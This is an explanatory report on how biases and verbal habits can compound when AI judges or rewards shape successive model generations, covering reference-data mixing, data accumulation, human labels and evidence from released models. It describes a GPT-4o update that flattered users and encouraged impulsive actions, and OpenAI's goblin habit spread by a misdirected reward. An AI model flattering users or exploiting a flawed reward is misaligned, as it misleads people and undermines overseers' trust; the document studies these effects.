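Restarting can't help in the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, because they assume that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly, whatever weights it started from. There, the remedy has to come from the data. Ferbach and colleagues also studied a version in which a share $\alpha$ of each generation's training data is reference data, and the rest consists of answers that won the judge's selection:

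$$p_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\, p_t(y)\, H_t(y)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is how common an answer is in the reference data, and $H_t(y)$ is the selection factor given earlier, which can never exceed the number of candidates $K$. Suppose that no answer is currently more than $M$ times as common as in the reference data. After another round, the most it can reach is $\alpha + (1-\alpha)KM$ times. If $\alpha$ is greater than $1 - 1/K$, this limit settles at

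$$M = \frac{\alpha}{1 - K(1-\alpha)}$$

When the judge compares pairs, the guarantee therefore holds only if more than half of the data are reference data. With 60 percent reference data, no answer can become more than three times as common as in the reference data, and with 90 percent the limit is 1.125 times. If the judge picks the best of four answers, reference data must make up more than three quarters of the total. Ferbach and colleagues state the result as an upper bound of $\log M$ on the KL divergence from the reference data, assuming the first model matches those data.

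This is a worst case, and limiting a mild bias takes far less reference data. In the earlier example, 10 percent of answers open with a compliment and the judge prefers those answers in 55 percent of mixed pairs. Without reference data, the share of answers that open with a compliment rises toward 100 percent. If a tenth of the training data is reference text in which 10 percent of answers have a compliment, the share stops at 28 percent. With a fifth it stops at 15 percent, and with half at 11 percent.

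The share always settles above 10 percent, because the judge's preference acts in every round. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$, their measure of how well answers score, stays higher than in the reference data if the scores vary at all. Reference data can thus limit amplification without removing it. In their experiment with a classifier's confidence as the score, the shares of the ten classes drifted apart, but they stayed roughly equal when real photographs made up two thirds of the training data.

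The reference data can also be answers saved from the original model. This works much like a KL penalty measured from that model, and it preserves whatever biases the original model had.

### One end state instead of many

Reference data have a larger effect when the judge changes along with the model, because the starting point can then determine which habit becomes dominant. Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, such a loop reaches the same end state from any starting point.

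A toy case illustrates the effect, though it doesn't describe any real judge. Suppose that the judge follows the majority with strength $c = 0.4$, in the earlier notation, and that half of the reference answers have the habit. If $d$ is the distance of the model's share from one half, the next distance is

$$d' = (1-\alpha)\,d\,(1.2 - 0.8\,d^2)$$

Near the balance point, the judge multiplies the distance from that point by 1.2 in each round, and the reference data multiply it by $1-\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is greater than one sixth, the product is below 1, so the distance shrinks. The table shows what happens to a model that starts at 55 percent.

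| Share of reference data | Round 10 | Round 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| 20% | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With 10 percent reference data, the habit no longer takes over completely, but where the model ends still depends on where it starts. A model that started at 45 percent would end at 17 percent. When reference data makes up more than one sixth of the total, the model ends at 50 percent from any starting point. In general the threshold is $c/(2+c)$, so for a judge with $c = 1$ it would be one third.

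The condition in Wei and colleagues' proof is far stricter. With the sharply selective judge in their main experiments, the proof guarantees a single end state only if selected model output makes up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. But in practice, the ten classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds even when 10 percent of the training images were selected model output and the rest were real photographs. This was true whether the judge initially preferred aeroplanes or cats.

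The content of the outside data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8 percent of the output while the judge initially preferred aeroplanes. When half the training data was outside data drawn evenly from all ten classes, these four fell to between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. When only a third was outside data, but nearly all of it came from the four classes, each kept at least 8.4 percent. A developer can therefore use less outside data, but only after identifying which answers the judge will disfavor.

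### Adding data instead of replacing them

Another approach is to keep all earlier data instead of giving each generation a fixed share of reference data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original set, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on unseen stories rose over the generations. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on an equally large set written entirely by their predecessor still got worse, though more slowly.

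The researchers used a simple linear model to explain the result. Each batch of synthetic data adds some random error. If each batch replaces all earlier data, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If a batch is one of $i$ batches, its errors have a weight of $1/i$ and add at most about $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65. A dataset that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model adds $1/i$ per generation, and that sum grows without limit. The table gives the approximate error relative to the first model's.

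| Models trained | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.6 |

This reassurance doesn't extend to a judge's bias, which, unlike random error, points the same way in every batch. Its contribution in round $i$ shrinks only as $1/i$, so the total keeps growing, though very slowly. In the compliments example, if equal batches of winners accumulate on top of the original answers, the share is 13 percent after 23 rounds, instead of over half. It reaches 14 percent after 100 rounds and about 18 percent after 1,000.

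In the news experiment by Wang, Cai and colleagues, accumulation slowed the growth of the right-leaning share in the smallest model but did not stop it, and it did not reduce the bias in Llama 2 7B under continual training. It worked better in their test of whether models favour factual over creative qualities, where the results came close to those with human data.

Image models trained on accumulated data can also lose rare features while keeping common ones. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with photographs of faces, these models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as men and women, but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

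Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. *Context Collapse* describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) replies that if new data are added to the old, the error will probably not grow without limit, even as the human share approaches zero. Both can be right, because the error can stop falling without starting to rise. Neither result covers feedback from an AI judge that favours certain answers.

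Training on an ever-growing dataset also takes more and more compute. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a method that uses less compute by training each generation on a fixed-size sample from the accumulated pool. This method also reduces collapse in experiments. But after nine additions, each the size of the original dataset, the original data make up only a tenth of the pool and about a tenth of any random sample. In the toy case with the majority-following judge, that is too little to stop the growth. A developer worried about bias would do better to keep the share of reference data constant.

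### Human labels as an anchor

Human-written reference text can correct a bias that human preference labels leave in place. If a model has started opening its answers with compliments, the text gives it examples of answers without them, and the correction gets stronger as the model moves further from the text. A preference label only ranks two answers that the model has already written, so when both open with a compliment, the label doesn't discourage the habit.

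Human labels can still change the average preference in the training data. Suppose that when only one of two answers contains a compliment, an AI judge picks that answer 60 percent of the time and people pick it 45 percent of the time. People would then have to supply at least two thirds of the labels to stop compliments from spreading. If people were indifferent, their labels would only slow the spread, like those of the neutral outside judge described earlier. Bharadwaj and colleagues' test suggests that people may be indifferent to flattery. A KL penalty measured from the original model would pull the trained model back toward the original, which indifferent labels would not do.

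A two-thirds human share would also be expensive. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled example costs $1.30, while generating and labelling a helpfulness example with AI costs about one cent. At those prices, a developer who spends 90 percent of the budget on people still gets 14 AI-labelled examples for each human-labelled one. To get two human labels for every AI label, the developer would have to spend 99.6 percent of the budget on people.

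Banerjee and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on either AI-labelled or human-labelled data. With AI-labelled data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then performance levelled off. On helpfulness, human-labelled data did better in two of the three models, but only at a cost of $13,000. On summaries, it was still behind at that cost.

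They also tried mixtures, spending 95 to 99 percent of a $13,000 budget on human data. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For example, Llama's summaries beat the reference summaries 52 to 56 percent of the time after mixed training, compared with 59 percent after training on human data alone and 72 percent on AI data alone.

The experiment covered only one round of training, and another AI model judged the results, so it doesn't show whether human labels would limit a bias over several generations. The AI judge agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but it could still share some preferences with the AI labeller. The finding suggests that adding many human labels may lower measured quality somewhat.

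A smaller number of human labels may help more if they guide the AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people labelled a "gold" set of preference pairs under strict rules, and language models used those labels as a guide when labelling many more. The researchers used the gold set to choose the best reward model, then looked for new examples similar to those it got wrong or predicted with low confidence. This focuses human effort on known mistakes, but it can still miss a bias that neither the annotators nor the gold set reveals.

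Developers can also use human labels for testing instead of training. For example, they can find out whether people favour compliments by showing them pairs of responses that differ only in the compliment. About 400 labels, which cost roughly $520, are enough to distinguish a 55 percent preference from indifference. Detecting a 51 percent preference would take about 10,000 labels and cost about $13,000.

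### When the anchor is biased

A model that reaches the same end state from every start can still be biased. In the toy case with the majority-following judge, suppose that 60 percent of the reference answers have the habit instead of 50 percent. With a reference share of 20 percent, the model now settles at 75 percent wherever it starts, because the judge magnifies the slant in the reference data. With a share of 50 percent, it settles at 62 percent. More reference data bring the model closer to the reference answers' 60 percent, but never closer to neutral than that.

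Data from people can also be a poor guide to quality. One of Banerjee and colleagues' sources uses Reddit scores as preferences, counting a comment as better if it outscored an earlier one on the same post. The researchers point out that these scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness. Models trained on this source were worse than untrained ones in all three model families, and filtering the data by topic and score did not bring them level with models trained on the better human source.

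Fixed training data can prevent collapse even if people didn't write it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language experiment. These stories kept the later models stable because they stayed in the training set unchanged, so any slant in them would have stayed too.

Reference data become less useful if they change along with the model. Suppose the developer in the toy case collects new web text for each generation, and some of it comes from the current model. With a reference share of 20 percent, balance becomes unstable once the model has written more than a fifth of the reference text. If it has written a quarter of it, a model that starts slightly above 50 percent ends at about 63 percent, and one that starts slightly below ends at about 38 percent.

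Text from a different model is also an unreliable substitute for human text. Wang, Cai and colleagues replaced part of a small Qwen model's news continuations with continuations by Llama 3.1 8B. When half came from each model, the right-leaning share rose from 0.62 to 0.72 over three generations of continual training. When only a fifth came from Qwen, the share rose from 0.60 to 0.70 in the first generation and then fell to 0.67. The larger proportion of Llama text stopped the bias from compounding but left it higher than at the start.

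Human text helped more when the researchers used it to choose among the model's answers. For each opening, the model wrote at least four continuations, and a scoring rule favoured fluent ones that resembled what the journalist had written. The researchers also selected more continuations of left-leaning articles, to offset their falling share. Together, these steps limited the growth in bias more than accumulation did on the news task. The method requires a human-written answer to every prompt, which developers have for old news articles but not for most questions that users ask an assistant.

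## What released models show

Experiments on this feedback loop use small models and few rounds of training. Released models are more realistic evidence, but outsiders see only the final model, and developers seldom explain where a behavior came from. OpenAI did explain one in April 2026, when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors increasingly often over several releases. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked to include them in the check. Since GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did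 not seem especially alarming at the time.

The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the investigators found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and to undercut pretension. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did.

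A playful instruction could explain part of that difference without any fault in training. To check the training, OpenAI took answers the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared those containing creature words with other answers to the same task. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

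That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but the habit spread to answers without it. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. If mentions of goblins doubled in Nerdy answers, they roughly doubled in ordinary ones too, from a much lower level.

The fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, also contained many examples with the words "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigators identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

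OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction told the model not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

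### What the goblin case establishes

OpenAI directly observed a reward that favoured answers with creature words, a matching rise in those words in answers the reward never scored, and the same words in a later model's training data. It inferred that rewarded answers become training examples, which make the next model more likely to repeat the habit. But OpenAI gives no count of those examples and no comparison with a model trained without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the reuse added. This loop could explain the higher rate of creature words in GPT-5.5. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit directly from the faulty reward, since it started training before anyone had identified the fault.

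The comparison of scores also doesn't show that the words themselves raised the reward. Playful responses may have earned a higher reward, as intended, and may also have mentioned creatures more often, as with the proverbs in the earlier example.

In this case, answers are the only documented route from one model to the next. OpenAI says earlier outputs might also end up in preference data, but it doesn't report finding the habit there or present evidence that one model's judgments passed it to the next. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from GPT-5.4's weights. The habit did spread from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones through shared weights, but within the training of a single model.

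The account also leaves out what produced the Nerdy reward. It was probably a language model, since a fixed rule could hardly recognise playfulness. If so, the case resembles the stock reassurances in Constitutional AI. Either way, the habit grew over several releases, but that growth is better evidence that a misdirected reward can spread a habit than that AI judges make biases compound.

### A flattering update that users liked

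Human feedback can cause similar drift. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

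Before release, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update.

As with the goblins, a reward added for one purpose seems to have encouraged something else, but here the judgements came from people. A drift towards flattery in a released model is not, by itself, evidence that AI feedback caused it. The effects of human and AI feedback are also hard to separate, because OpenAI's fine-tuning examples come from "humans or existing models" and the company doesn't disclose what made up its main reward signal. If that signal relied on AI judges, they were limiting the flattery that users' ratings encouraged. The shift also happened within one update, so it can't show whether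 flattery grows from one generation of models to the next.

### Flattery across releases

If flattery compounded over generations, newer models should flatter more. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies. Each model received 60 messages from a user leaning one way on a decision, such as how to divide an investment, and another language model counted the arguments for and against that leaning. All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

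This fits stability better than compounding, but it could also result from growth that developers keep correcting, or from opposing effects that cancel out. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater size and reasoning training increased resistance to it. The measurements may also hide a small trend. For releases added after April 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had to use a different model to count arguments because the first was no longer available.

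Commercial pressure may also keep flattery near a certain level. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with one they had instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. People who tried the GPT-4o update had reacted more favourably, but they were using it for whatever they liked, while the experiment gave participants set decisions to make.

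Flattery can vary considerably within one model family. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini on prompts designed to invite flattery or agreement, from 1 for none to 5 for enthusiastic validation. The mid-sized Flash model scored 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.71 in 2.5 and 1.53 in 3.0. The first two generations alone would have suggested amplification. One of the tested Gemini models assigned the scores, although an outside judge agreed with most of them.

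Measured sycophancy also depends on the test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with users' factual claims and the least on a test of subtler, personal validation. A model family could therefore become more sycophantic on one test and less so on the other.

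### Political leaning across releases

The evidence on politics is more contradictory. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire scored from −10 to 10 on two axes. On the economic axis, where negative means left, GPT-3.5 scored −6.59 and GPT-4 scored −5.40. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, added GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and found that the newer versions appeared less left-leaning, though still biased. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that OpenAI's own test showed a 30 percent reduction in bias compared with previous models.

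That trend is consistent with bias being corrected, but the correction may come from developers rather than from the feedback loop itself. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes months of work on a way to measure political bias, and a developer that measures a bias can also train against it.

*POW* (2025) concluded the opposite, that later models from most providers leaned further left. It gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an economic score of −3.0 and GPT-5-mini −6.2. Even in that study, Google's models did not move steadily in one direction. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored −6.6, 1.5 Pro −1.9 and 2.0 Flash −5.1.

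*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) tested models for uneven treatment rather than stated opinions. It asked them to praise or criticise paired subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and scored how balanced and helpful the answers were. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 67.5 percent, while the later Grok 4.3 averaged 48.4 percent. Scores rose and fell across successive GPT, Claude and Grok models, with no consistent trend.

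Model size could explain some apparent trends in bias across model generations. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that left-leaning bias increased with the number of parameters, so a developer whose models grew with each generation might seem to be amplifying a bias. If it later released a smaller model, it might appear to have reduced that bias deliberately.

The wording of the test can affect results more than any trend does. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* summarises a Washington Post audit in which 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The Post limited answers to 30 words and asked for simple language. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* describes a replication that removed these conditions step by step. The last step also removed questions on which one party's supporters largely rejected the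 position assigned to their side. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The replication still found a moderate left lean in most of GPT-5.5's answers when it scored their overall conclusions. But comparing two releases shows little unless both took exactly the same test, and even then the result may apply only to that test. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Chatterjee (2026) tried 300 variations of the Political Compass on eight models and found that instructions, language and answer format all strongly influenced the scores.

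### Favourite words

*Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with human writing and listed the 120 words that each model overused most. "Flickered" was on the list for 98.5 percent of the models, and "muttered" for 82 percent. This overlap between models from different developers suggests a common source, but a single comparison can't show whether the overuse is growing.

*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found that other words that mark a text as model-written changed between model generations. A habit that compounded without interference would persist and become more common. This turnover is consistent with correction, or with a new round of training that replaces one set of quirks with another. The study also cites Juzek and Ward, who concluded that the overuse of "delve", the best-known example, most likely came from training on human preferences. Some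 of the words they examined were three to five times as common in models' text as in people's.

### Are models growing more alike?

Models from different developers are becoming more alike, and this is the trend that looks most like compounding. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave open-ended tasks to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models. When the task was to think of unusual uses for an object, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For a broader set of requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

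Training on other models' text could cause this, in which case the loop would involve the whole industry rather than one laboratory. But Patel and colleagues note that they can't distinguish the effect of deliberate training on another model's answers from the effects of shared training data or common techniques. Models trained on the same websites could converge without ever learning from one another.

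This kind of measurement can also overstate how similar answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into two main groups, rivers and weavers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that 20 to 32 percent of answers with different ideas still passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold, just because they responded to the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this. In their own sample, 80.5 percent of the metaphors compared time to a river, and the rest were spread across many other images.

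*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time when asked for a tree. In 20 categories with comparable data from people, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers on average but only 36 percent of people's first responses.

Parikh then scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the other models. The score is in bits, and each additional bit means the answers are half as common. Later GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to give more conventional answers than their predecessors. Claude models' scores also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, but some of the newest models scored higher again, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh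 found no clear trend across the major developers. The growth is therefore consistent with compounding in some model families but not in the field as a whole.

Published checkpoints show where in training the similarity appears. The table follows one model that has them, OLMo 3.1 32B. The last column gives the share of the model's answers to "Pick a word" that were "serendipity", the most common answer across the 105 models, at 46 percent.

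| Stage | Unusualness (bits) | Matches the most common answer | Says "serendipity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.88 | 23% | 0% |
| After example answers | 2.44 | 54% | 14% |
| After DPO | 2.18 | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 57% | 2% |

Most of the change came from imitating example answers, although part of it was just learning to answer the question. Preference training added little, and it made "serendipity" less common. The pretrained model already favoured the usual answers. Parikh measured its probabilities for about six leading candidates in each category, and the most common one ranked first in 68 percent of categories, against 17 percent by chance. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) likewise conclude from their own experiments that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify such convergence but doesn't introduce it.

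Preference labels are not the main cause of the similarity in these models. Answers written by earlier models could still contribute. In OLMo's fine-tuning data, a simulated random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word.

### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the answers generated during training, their scores and the next model's training data. Outsiders usually have none of these. They would need the training data to tell whether a habit came from earlier models' answers, and the judge or its labels to tell whether the habit was rewarded. They also rarely know whether a release started from its predecessor's weights or from a new pretrained model.

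Comparing two releases doesn't establish why they differ, even when they are closely matched. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and found that the newer model adapted more to a user's stated ideology. The two differ at several stages of training, so the comparison can't identify which stage caused the change. Release notes sometimes help rule out causes. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a pretrained base but scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits in Parikh's census, so the difference must have arisen after pretraining. It could still have come from the data, the rewards or the sampling settings.

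A company's instructions can also change how a model behaves, even when the model itself stays the same. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instruction on political even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its balance score rose from 39 to 51 percent and its helpfulness score fell from 64 to 52 percent.

Developers also correct the quirks they notice, so released models are a selective record of what training produces. The flattering version of GPT-4o was fully available for only a few days, and an update that fails internal tests may never be released. A correction can make a loop look self-correcting. Mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 fell in mid-March 2026, but only because OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy personality. They rose again in GPT-5.5, which had started training before the cause was known.
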